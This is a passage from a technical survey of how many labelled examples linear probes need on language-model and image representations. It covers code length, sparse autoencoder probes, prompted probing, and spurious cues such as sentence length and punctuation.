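| Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | more than 31,936 |
| Surplus over a loss of 0.1 | 261 | 1,837 | more than 1,705 |

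The autoencoder is best with 60 labels but has the highest loss with 31,936. This is probably because it reduces each image to eight numbers, which gives a probe little to overfit but loses details that distinguish some digits. Even with 31,936 labels, loss and code length rank the autoencoder and the pixels differently.

Surplus description length can't yet rank the pixels against the autoencoder, because the autoencoder's figure is only a lower bound, and that bound is below the pixels' 1,837. The label counts are also imprecise, because the experiment tested only 20 training set sizes, each about 1.57 times the one before. The pixels may therefore have reached the target anywhere between about 20,400 and 31,936 labels.

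Whitney and colleagues probed ELMo for part of speech, using the probe from Voita and Titov. With 461 labels, the online code was shortest for the word vectors without context (885 nats, against 1,009 and 1,018 for the two contextual layers). With 474,838 labels, it was shortest for the first contextual layer (52,649 nats) and longest for the word vectors (92,403). The first contextual layer reached a loss of 0.1 after 237,967 labels and the second after 474,838, while the word vectors never reached it.

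The paper concludes that the best representation changes with dataset size, whether measured by accuracy or code length. For ELMo, this is true only of code length. The first contextual layer had the lowest single-probe loss at both sizes, although with 461 labels its loss was only slightly lower than that of the word vectors (0.74 against 0.75). The other two layers swapped ranks between the two sizes.

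### A reversal can move to the target

Whitney and colleagues say it is premature to judge representations on a small dataset, which is true if the aim is to predict which will work best with more data. But someone who will only ever have 461 labels wants to know which works best with that many, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary validation accuracy may be the right measure when the amount of data is fixed.

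Fixing a target loss makes the question explicit, but the ranking of representations may then depend on the target. In the parity example, if ε is raised from 0.1 to 0.5 bits, the noisy copy reaches the target with very few labels, while the raw bits still need about 100. In the digits example, the object network needs far fewer labels than the autoencoder at a target of 0.1 nats. At a target of 0.7, the autoencoder would need at most about 60 labels, and the object network would need more, since its loss was still 0.88 at that point. When two loss curves cross, the ranking depends on the number of labels or the target loss, whichever is fixed.

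Someone therefore has to choose the target and justify it. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. For practical systems, they would base the target on the system's requirements, such as 80% object detection accuracy. The benchmark rule suits few-label probes poorly because a model trained on the full dataset usually sets a target that no probe can reach with 50 labels.

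If no representation reaches the target, the experimenter learns only that each needs more labels than are available. With 60 digit labels, all three representations had the same result, "more than 60". This avoids a false ranking, but it also doesn't show the autoencoder's advantage at that size. Estimating surplus description length with guaranteed accuracy also takes a lot of data, because the paper's theorem assumes many independent datasets. With losses capped at 1, estimating a surplus over 1,000 labels to within 10 units at 95% confidence would require about 53,000 datasets of 1,001 examples each. In practice, the researchers sampled repeatedly from one dataset, eight times at each size for the digits and four times for ELMo.

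All of these measures depend on how the probes are trained as well as on the representation. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) consider trained probes an unreliable way to assess a representation, and report that one classifier's accuracy varied by up to about 8% between training runs on a task about the meanings of prepositions. They instead group the labelled vectors into clusters so that each cluster has one label and clusters with different labels don't overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear boundary can separate the training examples. With 17 part-of-speech tags, this method produced 17 clusters for four of the five language models and 1,487 for RoBERTa-large.

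This avoids training a classifier, but it can't help with very small samples. BERT-base's vectors have 768 numbers, so up to 769 of them in general position will form one cluster per label however the experimenter assigns the labels. Zhou and Srikumar also explicitly set aside sample complexity because they consider it more closely tied to classifiers. It is hard to say how many labels a probe needs without specifying the probe.

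### The most direct measure for few labels

ε sample complexity tests the argument from few labels most directly, because its result is a number of labels. Code length mixes the early part of the curve with everything after it, and usable information describes only the end. If the number of labels is fixed in advance and can't grow, the better choice is the loss at that number, compared with the loss from label frequencies alone, which is what Bayesian mutual information measures.

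ε sample complexity also works with accuracy as the target, and an experimenter can apply it to a control as well as to the trained model. Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech results show how. With a target of 90% accuracy, their language model's first layer needs at most about 9,500 labelled words. The random encoder needs somewhere between 9,500 and 95,000, and the lookup table falls just short even with all 950,000. With a target of 95%, the language model needs between 9,500 and 95,000 labels, and the random encoder doesn't reach the target with the whole training set.

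## Few-label probes on recent language models

Most of the language-model learning curves described so far come from networks of 2018 and 2019, with vectors of about a thousand numbers. The models researchers probed in 2025 and 2026 mostly have vectors several times as long, and the label is usually a yes-or-no fact about a whole text. A probe could need more labelled examples on these longer vectors if the extra numbers are mostly noise, but it could need fewer if the newer models' better training separates the classes more clearly.

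### From 90 labels to 900

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether a model needs an external tool, using 900 labelled examples, and then retrains it on subsets of them. The table gives the test AUC for each number of labels.

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.813 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
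| 225 | 0.872 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.908 |
| 450 | 0.880 | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| 675 | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| 900 | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.936 |

The paper infers that the signal is easy to extract with minimal supervision, because extra labels help less beyond half of the set. Each extra label does help less, but the last doubling of the labels helped at least as much as the one before it. Averaged over the six models, AUC rises by 0.013 from 225 to 450 labels and by 0.015 from 450 to 900. The second doubling reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 7.9% to 6.4%, so the curves had not levelled off at 900 labels. No model reaches an AUC of 0.9 with 90 labels, four do with 225, and the smallest does not at any label count tested.

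Probes on larger models do not always need fewer labels. Llama-3.3-70B's vectors have 8,192 numbers, twice as many as Llama-3.1-8B's, yet the two models perform almost equally well at 90 labels. Among the Qwen models, the one with four billion parameters does best at 90 labels and the one with 14 billion does best at 900. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports that larger models often need fewer positive examples, especially between one and ten, but this trend also has exceptions.

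### How much 113 tasks differ

Kantamneni and colleagues studied 113 yes-or-no tasks covering a much wider range of properties. They trained probes on vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best. They used 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 labels, each about 1.4 times the one before.

The highest AUC a probe can reach varies widely between tasks. The figures below are for ordinary probes on the last token, apparently trained on the full training sets.

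| Question about the text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Does it contain the phrase "living room"? | 1.000 |
| Is this text message spam? | 0.999 |
| Was this historical figure American? | 0.990 |
| Did this headline appear during the Trump administration? | 0.987 |
| Is this solution to a practical problem right? | 0.885 |
| Is this behaviour morally acceptable? | 0.833 |
| Was this historical figure a politician? | 0.750 |
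| Is this common-sense claim true? | 0.695 |

An AUC of 0.69 after ten labels would be poor on "living room" but close to the full-data score on common-sense claims. A few-label score is therefore hard to interpret without the full-data score for the same task.

A low final score may mean that the model doesn't encode the answer, that it encodes the answer in a form the probe can't use, or that some of the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to label 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset labelled for grammatical acceptability, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels.

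### Fitting a direction from a few vectors

A linear probe needs a direction, and there are several ways to get one from a small sample. The simplest is to subtract the class means:

*w* = *m*₊ − *m*₋

Here *m*₊ is the mean vector of the positive examples and *m*₋ is that of the negative ones. If the cut-off is halfway between the means, this is the nearest-prototype method that Sorscher and colleagues used for images. It has no settings to adjust, which is useful when there are no labels to spare for validation.

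Regularised logistic regression chooses *w* and an offset *b* to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*))) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

where each *yᵢ* is +1 or −1 and λ sets the penalty on large weights. At the minimum,

λ*w* = Σ *yᵢ rᵢ xᵢ*

where *rᵢ* is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label for example *i*. If λ is very large, *w* is close to zero and the probe gives all the examples in a class nearly the same *rᵢ*. The sum then points along *m*₊ − *m*₋, even if one class has more examples than the other. With a small λ, examples that the probe already classifies confidently have an *rᵢ* near zero, and the direction depends mainly on the few hard ones. In a sample of 20 texts, those may well be odd or mislabelled.

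The two methods are therefore ends of one scale, and experimenters often choose a penalty near the strong end. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses λ = 10,000 and reports stable results between 10 and 10,000. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that a value equivalent to λ = 1,000 worked best for ordinary probes on GPT-4o. The two values of λ aren't directly comparable, because how close each setting comes to the difference of means depends on the length and number of the vectors.

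Contrast pairs reduce noise before a probe is fitted. The experimenter writes each text twice and changes only the property of interest, as in "the soup was hot" and "the soup was cold". Suppose the model's representations of the two texts are *c* + μ and *c* − μ plus noise, where *c* represents everything the texts share and μ represents the property. Subtracting one from the other removes *c* and leaves 2μ plus noise. If the variance of *c* across pairs is nine times that of the noise in each direction, ten pairs estimate the direction of μ as precisely as 100 unrelated texts per class.

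Pairing helps only in finding the direction. A new text has no partner, so its content still adds noise to its score. The difference within a pair also includes everything else that changes with the property, such as the words "hot" and "cold" themselves.

Tillman and Mossing also tested Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT). It prompts the model with a question about the property, subtracts the resulting vectors within every pair of training texts, and takes the first principal component, which is the direction in which the differences vary most. The labels only determine which end of this direction means "yes". Using only pairs with opposite labels helped little or not at all. The texts in those pairs were unrelated, so subtraction didn't cancel their content as it would in true contrast pairs.

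A principal component can also be unrelated to the property being probed. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, because a few extremely large activation values appear at certain tokens. Leaving out the first token lowers that direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. If the probed vectors include vectors from such tokens, the first principal component will mostly separate those from the rest.

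### Sparse features as a preference for simple rules

A sparse autoencoder tries to replace the long list of numbers in a vector with a short list of recognisable features. For a vector *a*, it computes

*f* = *g*(*W*ₑ(*a* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ), and then *â* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

where *g* sets most entries of *f* to zero. Training makes the reconstruction *â* as close to *a* as possible while only a few features are active. This takes a great deal of text but no labels. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as mentions of living rooms.

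If one feature in a sparse dictionary matched the property exactly, a probe would need very few labels to find it. Suppose the dictionary has 131,072 features, each active in a random half of all texts. A wrong feature agrees with *n* labels by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of wrong features that agree with every label is about one after 17 labels and about 0.001 after 27. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 activation values, by contrast, can almost always fit a sample that small, whatever its labels are. Real features overlap and are active much less often, so this example is a best case, but it explains why sparse features looked promising for small samples.

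Kantamneni and colleagues built their sparse probes in four steps.

1. Pass the last token's vector through the sparse autoencoder.
2. For every feature, compute the absolute difference between its average over the positive training texts and its average over the negative ones.
3. Keep the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those features, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero.

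Steps 3 and 4 favor simple rules by limiting the probe to a few features and penalizing each one it uses. But the choice of features in step 2 also depends on the labels. One of the sparse autoencoders has about 193 active features per token. With one positive and one negative text, up to 386 features differ between them, mostly because the texts are about different things. The 16 largest differences may be unrelated to the property, and the probe can't recover a feature that step 3 has discarded.

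### Choosing a probe when all of them look perfect

To test whether sparse features help in practice, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who must choose among several kinds of probe without seeing the test set. They started with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small multilayer network, with ten settings of each. They picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. Then they added sparse probes with three dictionary sizes and two feature counts, and repeated the selection. The change in test AUC measures how much adding sparse probes helps this researcher.

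With very few labels, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, so validation could not separate them. The researchers broke ties in favour of a sparse probe. If ties had gone to the ordinary probes, a lack of improvement might only have meant that they never selected a sparse one. They also chose the sparse autoencoders partly by their test scores on the full-sized tasks, which if anything gave sparse probes a slight advantage.

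Each extra candidate increases the chance that a bad probe will score well on the validation data. Selection is only part of the explanation, though. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the strongest sparse probe directly with logistic regression, the sparse probe still did worse on average.

### No average gain at any training size

Adding sparse probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any of the 20 training sizes. Performance improved on some tasks and got worse on others. With the full training sets, the procedure picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

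The small-sample results were the same on Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers used layer 16 and one dictionary with about 55 active features per token. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, mentions that the core results also replicated on Gemma-2-2B.

In an early post about the project, written after a two-week research sprint, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels reported an advantage with fewer than about 100 labels. They later added that the results had become "substantially more negative".

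The sparse probe also appeared to gain an advantage from using every token, but much of it disappeared against a stronger ordinary probe. Taking each feature's maximum over the text raised the share of tasks on which the sparse probe won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probe was still using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues allowed both kinds of probe to use either the last token or the whole text, and included an attention probe that weights tokens among the ordinary probes, the sparse probe's share fell to 8.7%.

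This result is hard to reconcile with using learning speed to measure how well features suit a task. Better-suited features should reduce the number of labels needed, but on average these features didn't. The performance of single features partly explains why. For "living room", the best feature reached an AUC of 0.999, compared with 1.000 for the ordinary probe. For spam, the best feature reached 0.907 against 0.999, and for headlines from the Trump years 0.812 against 0.987. Where one feature is enough, the ordinary vector may already suit the task well enough, and on other tasks no single feature captures the property.

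The result is therefore stronger evidence against these dictionaries than against the idea that probes need fewer labels when given suitable features. Even a perfect dictionary might not help much, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary probes on these models may already learn from so few examples that a preference for sparse rules adds little.

### Dictionaries with a known answer

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-9B, so when a dictionary performs badly, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in that dictionary or in the whole approach. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial vectors from 16,384 features they defined themselves. Each vector has 768 numbers and combines about 34 active features. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a more general one is, just as "golden retriever"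 implies "dog".

They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on 200 million such vectors and used each learned feature to detect the true feature it resembled most. They scored detection by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true occurrences that are detected). The best type of autoencoder reached at most about 0.88. Logistic regression on the vectors themselves, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974.

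So sparse autoencoders recover features imperfectly even when the vectors are sums of sparse features. The comparison doesn't show how many labels each method needs, because the logistic probes had ample labels and the autoencoders had none. If a dozen labels were enough to identify the right learned feature, an F1 of 0.88 would be an excellent few-label result. A learning curve for both methods on these artificial vectors would show how many labels each needs.

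*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the dictionary, the set of feature directions a sparse autoencoder learns. In the paper's simulations, a method given the true feature directions recovered the active features almost perfectly. The directions learned by sparse autoencoders were often badly wrong, and neither a more careful search for active features along those directions nor more training data helped. In one simulation with 100 features, ten active at a time, probes on the autoencoder's features did worse than probes on the raw vectors at every training set size.

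An older technique did better there. It alternates between improving the dictionary and solving a separate optimisation problem for each vector to find its active features. With about 1,000 training vectors, the features it recovered had a correlation of about 0.98 with the true ones. It was less successful with thousands of features, so the simulations don't show that it would work equally well on a large model.

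On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, probes on this technique's features averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for raw vectors and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. A corrigendum adds and corrects standard errors in the Gemma results without changing the paper's conclusions. The lead over raw vectors is probably too small to matter much in practice, and these experiments didn't vary the number of labels.

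The paper also gives a reason why more labels might never be enough for a linear probe. Suppose *k* of *N* concepts are active in each text. Ignoring constants, a non-linear method can recover all of them from vectors of about *k* log(*N*/*k*) numbers, while a linear method needs about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*N*/*k*). For a million concepts with 100 active, that is about 920 numbers for the non-linear method and 20,000 for the linear one. A typical vector has 4,096, which is between the two. These figures are for recovering every concept at once, so a linear probe may still do well on a particular concept, as the accuracies on Gemma suggest.

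Delisle and Tan tested a different repair, in which they removed the dominant direction they had found and then trained sparse autoencoders. The direction also distorts these autoencoders, which reconstruct it from an arbitrary set of features that changes with the random seed. Removing it made the most important features far more consistent between seeds. But when they trained probes on 20 features for four text-classification tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

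### Asking the question before probing

An experimenter can also change the vectors by telling the model what to look for, which Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing. They tested it on GPT-4o with film reviews, passages that might contain harassment or violence, and the model's own answers to difficult factual questions. The probe had to classify these answers as correct or incorrect.

For violence, the procedure was as follows.

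1. Put the passage into the prompt.
2. Add an instruction to evaluate whether the passage contains violence and to answer "Yes" or "No".
3. Take the vector of the prompt's last token, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, before the model writes anything.
4. Train an ordinary linear probe on these vectors.

Putting the question both before and after the passage helped only slightly more than putting it only after. Putting it only after is useful when many probes run on the same text, because the model can process the passage once and then continue separately with each short question.

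Prompted probing was broadly the most data-efficient method in Tillman and Mossing's study. Its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was largest with few positive examples. They plot their curves against the number of positives and always add an equal number of negatives, so 10 positives means 20 labels in total.

The question probably makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. Without the question, the vector there mainly serves to predict how the text continues, and whether the passage was violent may matter little for that. Adding the question improves the probe, but a fast learning curve then reflects a regularity produced by the model and the question together, part of which may not exist in the vectors that the model computes when it simply reads the passage. The question also names the property in plain English, which gives the model information that the label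 count leaves out. A probe on vectors that follow an unrelated question would help to show how much of the gain comes from naming the property and how much from asking any question.

Tillman and Mossing found sparse autoencoders more useful than Kantamneni and colleagues did. Sparse probes that took the maximum over all tokens generally beat ordinary last-token probes, and with many labels they were about as good as prompted ones. Film reviews were an exception at small sample sizes, probably because the last token already carries most of the sentiment and the other tokens add noise. However, Tillman and Mossing didn't include the token-weighting probe that had removed much of the sparse probes' advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, so part of the advantage they found may come from reading the whole text. Combining sparse features with the prompt brought no substantial further gain.

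### Labelled examples in the prompt or in the probe

If the model can answer the question itself, it may not need a probe. Tillman and Mossing scored its direct answers by subtracting the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". (A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.) This amounts to a linear probe whose training needed no labels for the task. The model computes each logit by multiplying its final vector *h*, after a rescaling, by a fixed vector for that word, so the difference is

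(*u*_Yes − *u*_No)·*h*

and pre-training has already set both *u* vectors.

Direct answers were a strong baseline. With enough labels, ordinary, sparse and prompted probes could all beat them, by a wide margin on the factual questions. Giving a prompted probe the model's direct answer as an extra input worked little better than using the better of the two alone, which suggests that they use largely the same information. With few labels, LAT did about as well as prompted probing, but as labels were added it levelled off below the direct answers.

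The fairest comparison between a probe and the model's direct answers gives the model the labelled examples too. Tillman and Mossing put 1 to 32 of them in the prompt, each followed by its correct answer. This didn't improve the direct answers, although the same number of labels can train a useful probe. For harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the answers worse.

This doesn't mean that the model is worse at learning from examples in general. The passages on harassment and violence were often hundreds of tokens long, so 32 of them made a very long prompt. The instruction also named the category, so the examples may have added little. And because the measure was AUC, examples that made the model less likely to answer "Yes" across all passages could have improved its accuracy without changing its score.

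Tillman and Mossing point out that the model's direct answers would probably also improve with more careful instructions or room to reason before answering. A few-label probe still needs to be compared with them, because if a prompted probe with ten labels does no better than the model does with none, its success doesn't show that the probe learned anything from the labels.

### Generating more positives

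A language model can also use a few real examples to write new ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* started with one to ten real positives and used GPT-4o-mini to generate more. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.104.

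Using generated texts to increase the number of positives ten- or twentyfold produced worse probes than doubling it, particularly when there were very few real examples. The paper's tentative explanation is that the probes began to fit the generator's style. A set of 100 positives generated from five originals shouldn't count as 100 labels on a learning curve, because the new texts repeat the originals' peculiarities and add the generator's own.

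## When a few labels fit the wrong rule

A probe that learns quickly has found a pattern linking the vectors to the labels, but it may not be the one the experimenter intended. The training set only pairs vectors with "yes" or "no", so any other property that divides the examples the same way fits just as well. A small sample has fewer counterexamples to rule out such a property.

### Truth and length in 20 sentences

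Suppose an experimenter trains a probe for truth on 20 sentences. The ten true sentences are short and the ten false ones are long, perhaps because the writer added details to make the false ones plausible. Suppose also that each sentence's vector has one component for length (+3 for short, −3 for long) and one for truth (+1 for true, −1 for false).

The short true sentences have the vector (3, 1) and the long false ones (−3, −1), so subtracting the class means gives a direction proportional to (3, 1). Along this direction, a short true sentence scores 10 and a long false one −10. But a long true sentence has the vector (−3, 1) and scores −8, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe misclassifies every long true sentence and every short false one, even though the second coordinate is 1 for all true sentences and −1 for all false ones.

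If one of the ten true sentences had been long, the difference of means would still have pointed mostly along length, at (2.7, 1). Logistic regression with a very small penalty would do better, because it has to weight truth more than three times as heavily as length to classify that sentence correctly. The strong penalties that many experimenters use on small samples therefore make it harder for a single counterexample to correct the probe.

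A small sample may also contain no counterexample to the wrong rule. If a rule based on sentence length correctly labels 90% of a large collection of sentences as true or false, a random sample of five will contain no counterexample 59% of the time, and a sample of 20 will contain none 12% of the time. A sample of 200 will almost always contain one, unless the way the dataset was built makes length match truth.

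### Checks that the length probe passes

Fresh test sentences from the same source don't expose the problem, because the true ones are short there too. The probe scores 100%.

Code length doesn't expose it either. If the first four labels take one bit each and the other 16 take 0.1 bits each, the online code is 5.6 bits long, compared with 20 for the uniform code. By the counting argument, labels set by coin toss would give a code this short less than once in 20,000 times. The short code correctly indicates that the labels are related to the vectors, but it doesn't identify the relation.

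Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with both length and truth. A probe trained on shuffled labels scores about 50% on average, which makes the original 100% look even better. Comparing the trained model with a random encoder might raise suspicion if the random vectors preserve length and the probe learns equally fast from them. But if the trained model represents length more clearly than the random encoder does, the length probe passes this check too.

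### Checks that expose it

The most direct test uses sentences in which the two cues disagree, such as ten long true sentences and ten short false ones. The experimenter reports the score on these separately. A probe for truth should do about as well as before, while the length probe gets all 20 wrong. If these sentences were mixed with 20 ordinary ones, the length probe would score 50%, which looks like guessing and hides a consistent rule, much like RoBERTa-large's reversed answers about birth years.

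Another check is to train a classifier on the suspected cue alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts from a model's vectors whether it will answer a question correctly, includes two such baselines, one given only the number of words in the prompt and the other given the prompt's words, weighted by how distinctive they are. In the example above, a classifier given only the word count would also score 100% after 20 labels. This would show that these 20 sentences can't support a claim about truth, though it wouldn't prove that the probe on the vectors uses length. Conditional probing with length as the baseline would lead to the same conclusion, since the vectors can't improve on a perfect score.

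Both checks require the experimenter to think of the cue first. Sentences in which the cue disagrees with the truth take effort to write, but the checks need far fewer of them than a training set would. Ten can be enough, because a probe that is 90% accurate on truth would almost never get all ten wrong.

### From English to French

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes in ordinary conditions, with up to 1,024 labels, and tested them on 300 examples from each of eight datasets with altered inputs.

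- Two used existing, deliberately extreme versions of tests for grammaticality and logical entailment.
- Three used texts in another language, for tasks such as detecting the phrase "living room".
- Three concerned historical figures and used altered names or cartoon characters instead.

One study compared logistic regression on the model's vectors with a probe on the features of one sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose the autoencoder in advance, because validation data from the original distribution would have been a poor guide to performance on the altered one. The sparse probe often generalised worse, although one might expect a short list of recognisable concepts to hold up better when the wording changes.

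The "living room" task shows why. The next table gives the AUC of four single features on the original English texts and on French translations. A language model wrote the feature descriptions from examples of text that activated each feature.

| Feature | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms and parlours | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| Technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.922 | 0.451 |
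| Indoor locations and times of day | 0.870 | 0.618 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.732 | 0.648 |

The technical-terms feature almost passes for a living-room detector in English but does slightly worse than chance in French. It presumably picks up something else about how the dataset was put together. The living-room feature has the right description but fails in French because it doesn't respond to the translated text at all.

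Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features caused the failures by having a language model rank the eight strongest features by relevance on three tasks, then removing the least relevant. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for entailment. The third task, recognising politicians, seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the inputs, so they conclude that irrelevant features were not the main reason for the failures and that the relevant features themselves didn't carry over.

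It is debatable whether the living-room feature learned the wrong rule. The original question was whether an English text contains a particular phrase, and French texts don't contain it. A human who saw only the English examples couldn't tell whether the labels referred to the words or to the room. However many English labels there were, it would take a few French ones to settle this.

### Final full stops, text length and bad labels

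The same study found several cues unrelated to the intended question. In one task, the probe had to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. A single feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Because the probe used the last token's vector, it could use this difference directly.

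Text length, the cue in the invented example, also appeared in real data. One feature that responds to length reached an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic tasks, so a probe could order almost every pair of articles correctly without any information about their subject. The effect was milder for headlines from the Obama years, where a feature for strings of numbers reached 0.78.

Sparse features made these cues easy to spot because the features come with descriptions, but Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary probe could also reveal the punctuation cue. They ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and listed the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation. This check takes little effort and works even when the experimenter has no particular cue in mind. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, however, it might miss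 a cue that is only the second or third strongest.

Sometimes the labels are wrong. CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. A probe rejected this and other sentences with the same label, and many of them were doubtful. The researchers trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them on sentences where the majority vote of three language models contradicted those labels. A single sparse feature agreed with the vote most often, followed by a probe with 128 features, and the ordinary probe did considerably worse than both. A classifier that uses only one feature has little capacity to fit errors in its training labels.

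The vote isn't a perfect standard either, since it also rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is literary but grammatical. If a quarter of the labels really are wrong, a random sample of 20 contains five bad labels on average, and a probe that fits all 20 has learned something besides grammar.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result with probes for harmful intent in users' requests. Sparse features helped them find misleading correlations in the data. After they dealt with these, ordinary linear probes did better than sparse ones. Rajamanoharan and another team member also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent.

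### New combinations of familiar concepts

A probe can also fail on altered data because of how the model stores concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that when a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, a linear probe that is perfect on familiar combinations of concepts may fail on new ones.

For example, suppose a model represents three concepts as the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6), and represents a text as the sum of the vectors for the concepts it contains. The probe has to detect the first concept, and every training text contains either the first and second concepts or the second and third.

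1. The positive texts have the vector (1, 1) and the negative ones (−0.8, 0.4).
2. The difference between them is (1.8, 0.6), which gives the positives a score of 2.4 and the negatives −1.2. The halfway cut-off is 0.6.
3. A new text contains the first and third concepts, so its vector is (0.2, −0.6).
4. Its score is 0, and the probe wrongly answers that the first concept is absent.

Someone who knew all three directions could still work out which concepts the text contains, because no other pair adds up to (0.2, −0.6). The representation therefore contains the information, but the probe's boundary puts the text on the wrong side. In the training texts, the first concept appears exactly when the third is missing, a coincidence like the one between truth and length, and this pattern doesn't hold for a test text that contains both.

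### Test words that the probe has already seen

A probe may also fit the labels by memorising words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 probing datasets for ten tasks and found that many test items also occur in the training data. They argue that this overlap explains much of the success of random encoders, and that measuring code length may be unnecessary once the overlap is removed.

They trained probes on BERT, RoBERTa and randomly initialised copies of both. Then they removed every test item that a probe could have classified by looking up the same word or phrase in the training data, and measured how far accuracy fell. The next table gives results for a probe with one hidden layer on BERT, with the trained model first in each pair and the randomly initialised copy second. The accuracies before filtering are calculated from the drops they reported.

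| Task | Removed from the test set (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 97.1 | 97.1 / 82.9 | 84.3 / 48.8 |
| Named entities | 70.5 | 89.3 / 59.7 | 84.6 / 38.5 |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 62.2 | 93.1 / 65.1 | 86.9 / 44.1 |
| Whether two words are dependent | 68.0 | 90.1 / 82.2 | 86.7 / 80.1 |
| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 84.6 / 59.8 | 80.3 / 51.1 |
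| Relations between nouns | 3.4 | 65.5 / 26.1 | 65.0 / 26.0 |

For part of speech, filtering widened the gap from 14 points to 35, so the random encoder depended more on familiar words. Accuracy fell further for the random encoders in 11 of the 17 datasets. In four of the other six, there was little to filter out.

The filter probably removes more than its description implies. Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe it as removing items that had only one label in training. But if the 97.1% of Penn Treebank test words it removed each had a single, correct training label, a lookup table would get at least that share right, and Zhang and Bowman's got only 89.9%. The filter may instead remove any word that appeared with the right tag at least once in training. The remaining 3%, about 1,600 words, would then be new words and known words with tags they never had in training. Memorisation can't help with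 the new words and misleads a probe on the others, so the filtered score makes the random encoder look worse than it is on ordinary text.

The gaps are also large before filtering. For relations between nouns, the trained BERT leads the random one by 39 points, although only 3.4% of the test items are repeats. If so few test items are repeats, they can't explain why Voita and Titov's trained ELMo led its random version by only six points on relations. A better explanation is that their random ELMo kept its trained word vectors, whereas the random BERT kept no trained weights.

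### Does filtering replace code length?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt, on theoretical grounds, that code length is inherently better than an ordinary probe for comparing encoders. They start from the standard formula for code length, the loss of the best-fitting model plus (*k*/2) log *n*. For a given probe and a large dataset, the second term is the same whichever encoder produced the vectors, so only the loss can differ between encoders.

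The first term still depends on the vectors, so the formula allows two encoders to have different code lengths. At most, it implies that with enough data, the difference in code length approaches the difference in final loss. The datasets also aren't that large relative to the probes, for which the second term alone can far exceed the whole code length that Voita and Titov measured.

Their control task is probably the best reply to the proposal to filter out repeated words. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe was nearly as accurate on arbitrary tags as on real ones, but the arbitrary tags needed a much longer code. Every success on arbitrary tags comes from memorisation or luck, so the filter would leave only guesses to measure. Code length shows how many labels the probe needed to memorise the tags.

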